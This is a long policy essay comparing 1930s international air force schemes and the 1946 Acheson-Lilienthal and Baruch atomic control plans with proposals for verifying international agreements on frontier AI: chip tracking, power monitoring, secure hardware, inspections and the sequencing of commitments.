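British campaigners worked out staffing and bases in more detail than the governments did. In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a former professor of international relations, proposed a League force of about a thousand aircraft. He put the cost at no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. The chief of staff would come from a country such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because the great powers would not trust an officer from a rival. The bases would be in smaller countries, perhaps Sweden, Spain and Greece, where no powerful government could seize the aircraft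 and turn them on a weaker neighbour. Noel Baker wanted the force to fly only fighters, which he expected to face nothing better than converted airliners. In peacetime, detachments at airfields across Europe would watch for airliners being converted, so even this scheme relied partly on inspection.

A committee whose secretary was the editor Jonathan Griffin went further and proposed taking over the airliners. A single corporation, World Airways, would own all aircraft and aerodromes and draw no more than 10% of its staff from any one country. Private companies could run minor routes with permission. The public would buy shares through post offices. The corporation could not insure its property against war, so ordinary investors would lose money in any war that damaged that property, even one far from home.

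The New Commonwealth, a society that the philanthropist Lord Davies founded in 1932 to campaign for an international police force, presented its own scheme at a peace congress in Brussels in 1934. Davies had set out principles for such a force in a 1930 book. The League would have sole command, the force would be stronger than any possible enemy, and it would protect only the states that contributed to it, with no power to intervene in their domestic affairs. The society chose Palestine for the main base because the territory was easy to defend. But Britain governed Palestine under a League mandate, so the base would have been under a great power's control, which Noel Baker had tried to avoid. L.E.O. Charlton, a retired air commodore, preferred Tunis, which had the same drawback because France ruled it.

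The campaigners also disagreed about the crews. Squadron Leader R.E.G. Fulljames favoured separate national contingents, which governments would accept more readily. Charlton and most others wanted mixed units, because they thought an international spirit would develop only if men of all nationalities served together. National contingents would also have been easier for a government to call home in a crisis.

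Critics doubted that mixed units would work. The Spectator's *Winged Keepers of the Peace* (1935), a review of a similar plan by an Admiral Lawson, said airmen were more intensely national than any other group and the least willing to serve under foreign officers. The reviewer was unsure whether this would wreck the force in a crisis. He also expected airlines to suffer without international competition, though he thought security was worth it. He noted that the British Empire depended on Britain for air equipment and training. J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, objected that no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace, so the League would have to become a super-state before it could have an air force. The left-wing journalist H.N. Brailsford feared that the existing League would use an air force to create "a stifling international despotism".

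*The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), the chapter on these schemes in Zaidi's longer history, links them to British enthusiasm for aviation and British air power as well as to the fear of bombing. The choice of Palestine fits that reading. A country has less reason to fear an international air force if it expects to have a large say in it.

### The case against relying on inspection

In 1946, Lilienthal's board first considered the most popular idea of the time, a treaty that banned atomic weapons and sent inspectors to enforce it. The members studied how this would work and unanimously rejected it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve many of the same steps. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the material through every stage from the mine onward, looking for diversions from lawful work. The board cited an estimate that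 one diffusion plant, a factory for separating uranium isotopes, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to question people of every rank and track where a country's scientists, and probably its students, worked. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else.

The inspectors would also know less than the people they were inspecting. The technology was changing quickly, and inspectors could not search intelligently for a device if they had never heard of the principle behind it. A competent agency would need experts as good as the operators' own, but the board doubted that such people would take a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

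The board thought the main difficulty was that even a large and expert inspectorate would not remove nations' reasons for competing. As long as each nation ran its own plants, it would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. Competition for uranium would make matters worse.

Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the board's draft played down the need for inspection too much, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972). Lilienthal accepted changes, but the report stayed negative about inspection as the main safeguard. Later experience weakens the claim about recruitment. Wu noted that the IAEA's inspectors were professionals in nuclear materials accounting, rather than the visiting researchers the board had imagined, so an inspection agency could evidently find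 staff. But the IAEA did not have to police a race between the superpowers, so its record is weaker evidence about the argument from rivalry.

### What the Authority would have done

The board proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. Only the Atomic Development Authority would be allowed to mine uranium, so any other uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owner said about its purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the opening of such a mine a "red light". The same would apply to a separation plant or a large reactor. Inspectors would look for plants that should not exist instead of trying to detect misuse of lawful ones, which is much harder.

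The Authority would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and held the stockpiles. It would also have owned and operated the plants that made bomb material, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It could have supplied the heat from its large reactors as steam or electricity at the plant gate, leaving the host country to distribute it.

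The Authority would have licensed the safer activities and leased out denatured material for them. A government that wanted a research reactor would have submitted the design for approval and advice. Power reactors would have followed some years later, once there was enough fuel. Licensed power reactors would have had no place to insert fresh uranium, so that their operators could not easily use them to make plutonium. The Authority's engineers would have visited often to help the operators, and the board thought the engineers would learn more this way than by formal inspection.

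The Authority would also have done its own research, including research on atomic explosives. It needed this research to know which activities were dangerous and how someone might cheat. It would thus have become the leading expert on atomic weapons. The board saw this as a strength, because interesting research would attract good scientists. The Authority's staff would have come from many countries. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The report leaves many practical questions to later negotiators, such as how to compensate mine owners and which mines to work when the world does not need them all.

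The plan's early warning was to begin at uranium mines. The board mistakenly believed that useful uranium was rare enough for an international body to control. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) points out that prospectors had found much more of it by the 1950s. Owning every deposit was then no longer workable. This would have weakened the plan but not ruined it, because separation plants and large reactors were still hard to hide.

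### What Baruch changed

According to Wu, representatives of mining interests sought Baruch out before he presented the plan to argue against international ownership. One executive warned that an international administration would upset wages and be extremely difficult to manage. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's team, doubted that the Authority could control every source of ore. His colleague John Hancock pointed out that uranium could be a by-product of mines important to a country's economy, which that country would refuse to give up. Hancock preferred more inspection. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and they did not settle the question.

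Baruch's team adopted the vaguer word "dominion" for the Authority's power over raw materials. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that the form of control would depend on the deposit and should interfere as little as possible with existing "private, corporate and state relationships". The Authority would still manage the plants that made dangerous quantities of bomb material and own their output. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Baruch shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private industry. A later American memorandum would have given the Authority complete ownership of mined uranium and thorium but left the mines with national operators.

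Allowing private companies to mine uranium removed the earliest of the board's warning signs, because a new mine was no longer evidence of a violation. Inspectors would have had to check whether lawful mines reported all their ore, which is the kind of work the board had designed the Authority to avoid.

The concession to the mining companies left more of the industry in national hands, but it did not satisfy the Soviet Union, which objected to inspection as well as international ownership. Gromyko said in July 1946 that the proposed inspection was irreconcilable with national sovereignty. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let an outside body interfere in a state's internal affairs.

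UNAEC tried to make international ownership less alarming. Its second report, in September 1947, described ownership as a trust that the proposed agency would exercise for all the signatories jointly. The treaty would closely limit what the agency could do with its materials and plants, and nations would have to agree to the location of facilities on their territory. States eventually created instead the IAEA, which owns no nuclear plants.

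### One project for AI, or many under inspection

Proposals for AI again divide between inspection and international ownership. Many would leave data centres and models with their present owners and have an international agency inspect them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes roughly this approach during the halt it would impose. Others would create a joint project. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, explicitly revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea, while acknowledging that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

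*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several schemes for joint projects, which differ in how much they would forbid. Elliot Jones discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *Taking Control* would make a multinational project the only lawful developer of the most advanced systems. Any country may build its own particle accelerator, however, so an AI laboratory modelled on CERN would add one more developer to the race unless a treaty stopped the others.

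Some proposals combine the two approaches. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs an inspectorate with a partnership of governments and companies that would carry out the largest training runs. The United States and its allies would lead the partnership, and China would presumably see it as a stronger rival. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers Scher and colleagues' idea of a global project as a way out of a halt on AI development. The project would proceed cautiously while everyone else stayed under the original limits.

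A joint AI project would help inspectors less than the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have. The Authority's ownership of reactors would have given inspectors a clear sign of cheating while letting the reactors keep running. A ban on large training runs provides such a sign without joint ownership, so governments need a joint project only if they want someone to build the most advanced AI. Even with a joint project, inspectors would have to check everyone else, because a large data centre has many lawful uses and its existence doesn't prove a violation.

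An international operator of all the largest data centres could solve that problem. It would rent out computing time for approved work, much as the Authority would have leased reactor fuel. But data centres serve banks, hospitals and shops as well as AI developers, so the operator would take over a far larger part of the economy than uranium mining was in 1946.

Staff loyalty would matter more than it did for the League's air force. A disloyal pilot could steal one aircraft, and everyone would notice, whereas a disloyal engineer could copy the model. Even a loyal engineer would eventually go home knowing how to build another. A 10% limit like that of World Airways would also exclude many qualified people, since so many of them work in the United States and China. Inspected national development avoids these problems because the developers can stay loyal to their own country or company, and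 only the inspectors need everyone's trust.

Inspectors of national AI programmes would have the weakness that Lilienthal's board described, because a public agency would struggle to match the salaries at AI companies and its staff would hear of new training methods late. A joint project would employ the experts itself. The Atomic Development Authority that the board proposed could have studied bomb designs without setting off a bomb, but a joint AI project would have to keep building stronger models to keep its lead, and those models are the main danger for anyone who fears losing control of AI.

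Choosing a location for the project is also hard. Noel Baker's small neutral countries would be less likely than a great power to misuse a data centre, but they could not defend it, and few could spare as much electricity as a city uses. Lilienthal's board admitted that the Authority could not defend its plants either. It relied instead on delay, estimating that a state that seized the plants would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. A government that seized a data centre with a finished model inside might be able to use the model the same day. Inspection leaves the machines where they are, so it creates no new target for seizure, but it also leaves the United States and China with the advantage they already have.

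Brailsford's worry about despotism applies with more force to AI, since a League air force would at least have needed thousands of willing airmen. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state. It also says that ending competition between companies would have an advantage, because the members could decide together how much effort to spend on safety. Leaving development to a few companies concentrates power too, but they can expose one another's mistakes and take one another's customers. A single project would have no such rivals, so its members would have to supervise it themselves. The board wanted to limit the Authority's power by leaving every safe activity in national or private hands, but an AI project would keep the most capable models, which are likely to bring the most power.

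A national monopoly would carry some of the same risks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a single project, directly controlled by the US government, to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people). It concludes that a carelessly designed or poorly secured project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. An international project would need at least as much care, because its staff and overseers would come from rival states.

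Private owners would probably resist international ownership harder than they did in 1946. The American government had paid for the bomb plants and controlled them, yet objections on behalf of the mining industry still changed the official plan. AI companies own the models and much of the hardware, and they employ the people who know how to use both. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes how a government could avoid formal nationalisation by monopolising the necessary computing resources. This would in effect ban advanced training elsewhere while leaving the companies in private hands. An international body could do the same only if the countries with the most chips acted together. It might also offer the companies shares in the project in return for their cooperation, but they would probably prefer inspection, as Hancock did.

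The board wanted each major power to have some of the Authority's plants on its own soil, as insurance in case the Authority collapsed. If a joint AI project collapsed, its members could be even more equally placed, because each could easily keep a complete copy of the model. One closely guarded system would immediately become several national ones, and trained staff would go home to improve them. The members could promise to delete the model, but none could be sure that the others had kept no copy. If an inspection agreement collapsed, the inspectors would leave and national developers would resume roughly where they had stopped, with the same country in the lead. A government that doubts a joint project would last therefore has good reason to choose inspection, even if it accepts all the board's objections to inspection.

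## Why inspection reveals too little or too much

A government that prefers inspection to a joint project still has to decide how much the inspectors may see. If they see too little, its rival will keep suspecting a hidden programme. If they see a great deal, the rival also learns things that are unrelated to the agreement but would help it in an arms race or a war. This transparency-security trade-off was present in the atomic negotiations from the start.

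### Soviet objections to inspection

The United States wanted enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb programme. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's history *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, as reviewed in Times Higher Education, argues that neither state could accept even a 1% chance of the other cheating. To approach that level of certainty, inspectors would have had to travel all over a country that admitted few foreigners. American war planners knew so little about Soviet geography that they relied on captured German aerial photographs. Inspectors searching for uranium plants would also have located the railways, power stations and arms factories that bombers would target. They would have seen the prisoners who worked in uranium mines, and a police state had good reason to fear foreigners who could question anyone in private.

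Few documents record Stalin's reasons, so the claim that he feared exposing targets is partly an inference from what inspectors would have seen. His opposition is better documented, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that he was firmly opposed to letting foreign missions into the country to inspect or monitor it. They find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

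On 28 April 1946, before Baruch had presented his plan, the American ambassador in Moscow predicted in a telegram that the Soviet government would hold out for full technical data on atomic explosives and for freedom to use the data without "any form of observation, supervision or control" (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). In October a Soviet diplomat, A.A. Sobolev, confirmed much of this when he told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

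Gromyko made a different argument to the other delegations. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private committee meeting at the end of July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations, never inspection, could guarantee peace. He had a point, since inspectors can only report a violation, but a promise to cooperate doesn't reassure a government that doubts its rival's willingness to do so.

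The Soviet position then softened, at least on paper. Documents from Stalin's files, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned in October 1946 that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In June 1947 the Soviet delegation added that inspectors could visit declared mines and plants periodically, and investigate further if they suspected a violation. Western governments replied that visits to declared plants would not uncover secret ones. The limits on access that protected Soviet secrets also meant that inspections could prove little about compliance.

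Secrecy was also one of the few advantages the Soviet Union had. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, who said its only two advantages were that Americans didn't know about its atomic progress or its uranium. The United States had secrets of its own, including its stockpile of only about nine bombs in the summer of 1946. A thorough inspection would have shown Stalin how small that stockpile was.

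The trade-off may not have decided the outcome. Stalin had ordered a crash atomic bomb programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. If so, even an inspection system that revealed no secrets would have failed, and the complaints about foreign interference were partly an excuse. But even a Soviet leader who wanted a deal would have had to admit the same inspectors to the same places.

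### The minimum and maximum level of monitoring

Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem formally in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They think the fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. They use their model to show why a state might refuse such inspections.

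State B can build a new weapon, and state A wants to prevent that. Under a deal, B stays unarmed and A rewards it with a better settlement of whatever they are quarrelling about. B may still try to arm in secret. In each round of the game, A has a chance *τ* of detecting the attempt. B keeps to the deal if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

The left side is what B risks losing. *S* is the most A can offer as a reward, and equals what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. B loses *S* if A detects the secret programme before it succeeds. B also loses it if the programme succeeds, which has probability *λ*, because A then finds out anyway. The right side is what B hopes to gain. *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once it has the weapon, *V* is what it gets if the deal collapses without one, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The factor *δ*, a little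 below 1, discounts the next round. With everything else fixed, a higher *τ* makes cheating less attractive, so there is a minimum level of monitoring needed to deter B from cheating.

There is also a maximum level of openness. Through the access that raises *τ*, A learns where B's forces are and how good they are, which improves A's prospects in a conflict. Above the maximum, A would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. B foresees this and refuses to open up that far. A deal is possible only if the minimum level of openness is no higher than the maximum.

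If inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, there would be no maximum level of inspection, and the model would allow a deal however strongly B was tempted to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This result assumes that enough access makes detection certain, which is doubtful for AI because models and training methods are so easy to hide.

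A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two limits can conflict. Suppose B gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 10 if caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is

30(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 30 − 40*p*,

which falls to zero at *p* = 75%. Anything lower fails to deter B. For A, suppose that keeping the deal is worth 52 and breaking it is worth 40, and that A's own spies and satellites detect cheating 30% of the time. Inspections raise that figure, but each extra percentage point also teaches A enough about B's weaknesses to make breaking the deal worth 0.4 more. A better sensor, which reveals less about anything except compliance, halves this to 0.2.

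| Chance of detection | B's expected gain from cheating | A's value from breaking the deal, ordinary inspection | A's value from breaking the deal, better sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 6 | 52 | 46 |
| 75% | 0 | 58 | 49 |
| 90% | −6 | 64 | 52 |

With ordinary inspection, A keeps the deal only up to a detection rate of 60%, while B needs a rate of at least 75% to stay honest, so no detection rate works for both. With the better sensor, any rate from 75% to 90% works. If better satellites let A detect half of all cheating without B's help, A would keep the deal under ordinary inspection up to a rate of 80%, so rates from 75% to 80% would work. These figures are for fixed shares of the savings, whereas the full model also lets the two states bargain over the shares. American negotiators used the better kind of sensor in the 1980s, when they devised a way to tell whether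 a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without exposing the design of the permitted ones.

### Evidence from Geneva and Iraq

The model fits the disarmament talks between the wars fairly well. Governments agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could easily count them. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which would have required inspectors. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned the cabinet that investigators might discover stocks of war material that had fallen "to a dangerously low level". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against German attack, and ministers feared that inspection would show the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

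Inspection itself was feasible. Allied officers had supervised disarmament in the 1920s in Germany, which had lost the First World War and could not refuse. Coe and Vaynman find that both the British and the French thought the supervision worked.

Iraq shows how the trade-off can involve a ruler's own survival. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes while the United States encouraged plots against Saddam Hussein. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors who investigated the concealment also learned how he was protected. The CIA reportedly placed agents on the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to palaces and security offices, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. An AI developer that turns inspectors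 away from a building might likewise be hiding a forbidden training run or only an ordinary military project.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always cite espionage as their objection. The British papers are still fairly convincing because they were confidential, so the ministers had no audience to impress.

### What AI inspectors would need to know

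*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) organises the problem around three things inspectors would have to establish: where the AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether tests of a model are genuine. The last includes checking that the model a developer submits for testing is the one it uses.

Inspectors with access to a model's weights could copy them. Training methods are nearly as easy to steal, since a good engineer may need only a short description. Inspectors would also see how a data centre gets its power and cooling, which would help a saboteur. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. A leak could therefore do more damage than most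 leaks from a reactor inspection.

On 24 November, researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the options. They divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. The terms suggest that oversight relies on people such as inspectors and whistleblowers, proof relies on evidence that a computer can check, and infrastructure means the chips, cables and buildings themselves. The researchers caution that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing.

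### Tracking the chips

Under Scher and colleagues' plan, intelligence and police agencies in the member countries would first find existing chips through sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, tips from insiders and inspections of suspicious sites. Any cluster larger than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also track new chips as they leave the factory, which is practical because so few companies can make them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later take over some of the work, so that inspectors could visit less often. The United States and China could also continue to gather their own intelligence. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks.

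The rules track chips rather than buildings, and Scher and Thiergart give several reasons for this. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so that several small data centres can act as one large one. But a census of chips has to be very accurate. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. To reach the proposed ban at 10²⁴ operations in ninety days, a cheat needs

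10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹ × 90) ≈ 320 chips.

In a country with two million such chips, that is 0.016% of the stock. Chips already get past US export controls, and in 2025 US prosecutors charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Tracking new chips looks achievable with present methods, but finding every old one does not, at least at that level of accuracy.

Satellites and power meters are not enough on their own. Satellite imaging is a mature method and the least intrusive one available, because it needs nobody's permission. It can reveal the construction of a giant data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines. A site with 320 chips is harder to spot, because the chips and their cooling draw only about half a megawatt, not much more than a large supermarket. Satellite images also cannot show what chips are computing. Training tends to produce regular swings in power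 use as thousands of chips work in step, while answering users' questions produces a pattern that follows demand. A meter at the site could in principle distinguish the two, but a government trying to cheat could run dummy calculations to disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart expect power readings alone to be unreliable against such a government, though inspectors would do better if they could briefly see the code and learn what power pattern each kind of work produces.

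Site visits need no new technology, so countries could start them immediately. Inspectors count the chips, check serial numbers and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. But the visits also reveal the layout of the building and give inspectors a chance to recruit spies among the staff.

A chip could instead report its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Repeating the test from several servers narrows down the region without giving a precise address, so an attacker learns little. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can answer from somewhere else. In December 2025 Nvidia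 said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Optional software is useful for honest owners, but a treaty would need a version that a hostile owner can't remove.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limits on the connections between chips. When many chips train one model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. A full set of corrections is about as large as the model itself, or 200 gigabytes in the earlier example, while an answer to a user is a few kilobytes of text. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, but allow each group only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still serve users, but a large training run across many groups would be very slow. Inspectors would have to examine the cables, but not any code or weights. The method needs only small changes to existing equipment.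 Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

### Checking what the chips compute

Where training is legal up to a limit, inspectors need some information about the work itself. One approach is to account for how the chips' time was used. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours available in a thirty-day month. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 690,000 chip-hours, or a little under 5% of that. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for more than about 95% of the month, too little time remains for a forbidden run. But a cheater could spread the run over a year, in which case the unexplained share would have to stay below 0.4%.

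To confirm an entry in the books, inspectors can rerun part of the work. The developer records its code, data and intermediate results, and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, which reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change. The inspectors pick entries at random, rerun them and compare the results. If 5% of equal-sized entries are false, and a rerun always exposes a false one, then sixty checks catch at least one with probability

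1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only 0.4% are false, the same confidence takes about 750 checks. The inspectors need the developer's code and data for the rerun, so the rerun has to take place on computers both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, since each government would suspect the other of tampering with the machines.

Engineers have started to build parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from mid-2026, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the cables, and a method called DiFR checks whether the outputs match the model the operator claims to be running. In a November 2025 paper on DiFR, Adam Karvonen and colleagues reran a model's answers with the same random choices and could almost always recognise a cheaper, compressed substitute from about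 300 word fragments of output. This is good evidence that an inspector who has a copy of a model can identify it from its answers. It is weaker evidence that an inspector could catch an undeclared training run.

Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools on H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. Amodo announced this work but gave no results. Demand for such tools has grown, and on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support developing them.

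Secure hardware might let inspectors test a model without seeing it. Some processors and AI chips can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the machine that runs only code both parties have approved and keeps the data hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer supplies the weights, the inspectors supply the test questions, and only the score comes out. Companies already sell this technology, but it was not designed to withstand a government with unlimited time alone with the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems and used them to get around the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. A state that wanted to cheat could do the same in private, because it would own the servers.

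Sturdier versions would put a separate security processor next to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and block connections to unlisted chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Those two years have now passed, and the work Amodo describes is still at the pilot stage.

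In theory, cryptography offers the best way to avoid the trade-off. A zero-knowledge proof shows an inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could prove, for example, that a training run followed the approved code and stopped after a certain number of operations, while keeping the data and the resulting weights secret. But producing the proof takes many times more computation than the work it describes, so for now the method suits only small models and narrow claims. A proof about one run also cannot reveal another run on undeclared chips, so cryptography cannot replace the census.

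### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and these are the only methods that can detect almost any kind of violation, including secret research that uses few chips. A whistleblower programme would need a safe way to contact the agency, protection from dismissal or prison, and probably a new home abroad for the informant's family. Governments could set one up quickly, but people might not use it, especially where informing a foreign body might count as treason. An agreement can hardly rely on chance defections like the one in Iraq, where inspectors learned about much of the biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel.

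A whistleblower who reports only a violation reveals little else. Interviews are riskier for the inspected state, because an inspector who can talk privately to any engineer can also try to buy the training code from them.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could avoid the trade-off. It would have full access to the inspected state but tell the other side only whether that state was complying. Both governments would have to believe that the third party was honest and that no foreign service had infiltrated it, and the Iraqi case gives them reason to doubt this. An AI agency would be an unusually attractive target for infiltration because its staff could access both countries' best models.

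It may help if rivals build the tools together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that verification is one of the better subjects for joint research, judged by the risk of advancing dangerous capabilities or exposing secrets. They also warn that a partner could plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. Each side would therefore want to take the finished device apart and examine it, which favours simple designs such as the thin cable over complicated ones such as a secure processor.

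### Better tools and smaller bargains

Improved monitoring does not always make agreement easier. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman points out that technologies such as small satellites and AI can also make espionage more effective. In the invented example above, if new analysis software doubled the militarily valuable information A learns from each ordinary inspection, the safe maximum would fall from 60% to 45%, further below the 75% needed to deter B.

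Daley applies this to AI. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and equipment purchases, the reports might reveal when the laboratory's next model is due. The inspected state also has to worry about what future AI systems will extract from data it hands over today. If it supplies less data as a result, its rival becomes less certain of its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the rival state can use that uncertainty to demand more access.

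He proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected party can check for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but notes that this does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. That caution seems right, because most of the methods that leak least are also the least mature. Where the technology is immature, Scher and Thiergart would substitute physical access, which states have usually refused.

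Governments can also reduce the monitoring they need by agreeing to weaker limits. Coe and Vaynman observe that an agreement limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows none, because a few hidden weapons matter less. Daley considers a modest bargain for AI, in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without any cap. If the threshold for declaring a run were 10²⁶ operations, a cheat who wanted to finish an undeclared run of that size in ninety days would need about 32,000 H100s, a hundred times as many as for a run of 10²⁴. Those chips would draw around 50 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity records, so inspectors would need much less access to the machines. Such a bargain would give warning of a rival's progress but would not stop it. A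 government that expects a short lead in AI to become permanent would have little interest in giving even that warning.

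## The order of steps: who gives up what first

Two governments that agree on what inspectors may see still have to decide who must act first. A government can accept every obligation in a plan and still reject the plan because of its schedule. If it must disclose its secrets in the first year and its rival doesn't have to scrap weapons until the fifth, the rival has four years to collect the secrets and leave the agreement. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but much of their disagreement was about the order of the steps.

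### The stages of the atomic plans

Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, made the simplest suggestion in September 1945. According to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*, he told Truman that the United States might offer to stop all weapons work if the Soviet Union did the same, and might impound its existing bombs if the two countries agreed to ban the bomb as a weapon of war. Both sides would have stopped together without revealing much, but nobody could have checked whether the Soviet Union had stopped. Truman's cabinet was unenthusiastic and mostly discussed whether to share information. In polls that month, about 70% of the public and over 90% of congressmen opposed sharing atomic secrets.

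Bush's plan of November 1945 had three stages. First, all nations would open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information, such as on industrial uses, and set up an inspection system. In the last stage, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the United States would convert its bombs.

Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945) suggested that it keep making bomb material but announce, at a suitable point in the talks, that it would not assemble the material into bombs. It would store the material in bars for future power plants and invite inspectors to see them once an inspection system was working. They wrote that this would merely make the material unavailable for bombs "without a period of preparation". If the talks collapsed, the United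 States could still turn the bars into bombs after a delay, but it could never make a disclosed bomb design secret again. Baruch's proposals did not include this idea.

The American, British and Canadian leaders endorsed the general approach when they called for a UN commission that would work in separate stages, with the completion of each stage creating the confidence needed for the next. The resolution that set up UNAEC used the same words. Wu writes that the Soviet government accepted them in Moscow mainly in return for a close link between the commission and the Security Council.

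The Cohen-Pasvolsky plan, which Byrnes took to Moscow, allowed a stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Under a strict sequence, any government could delay the whole process by dragging out one stage. But if stages overlapped, the exchange of information could begin before inspection was in place. Senator Arthur Vandenberg and several colleagues complained to Truman about this in December and insisted that safeguards come before disclosure.

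Lilienthal's board initially wrote almost nothing about stages, except that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Its members expected an orderly transition but thought a written schedule would imply distrust of other nations and give the plan a "made-in-America stamp". Acheson's committee insisted on a schedule. Groves wanted it to be as explicit as possible, to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The board unhappily gave in because otherwise someone else would have written the section.

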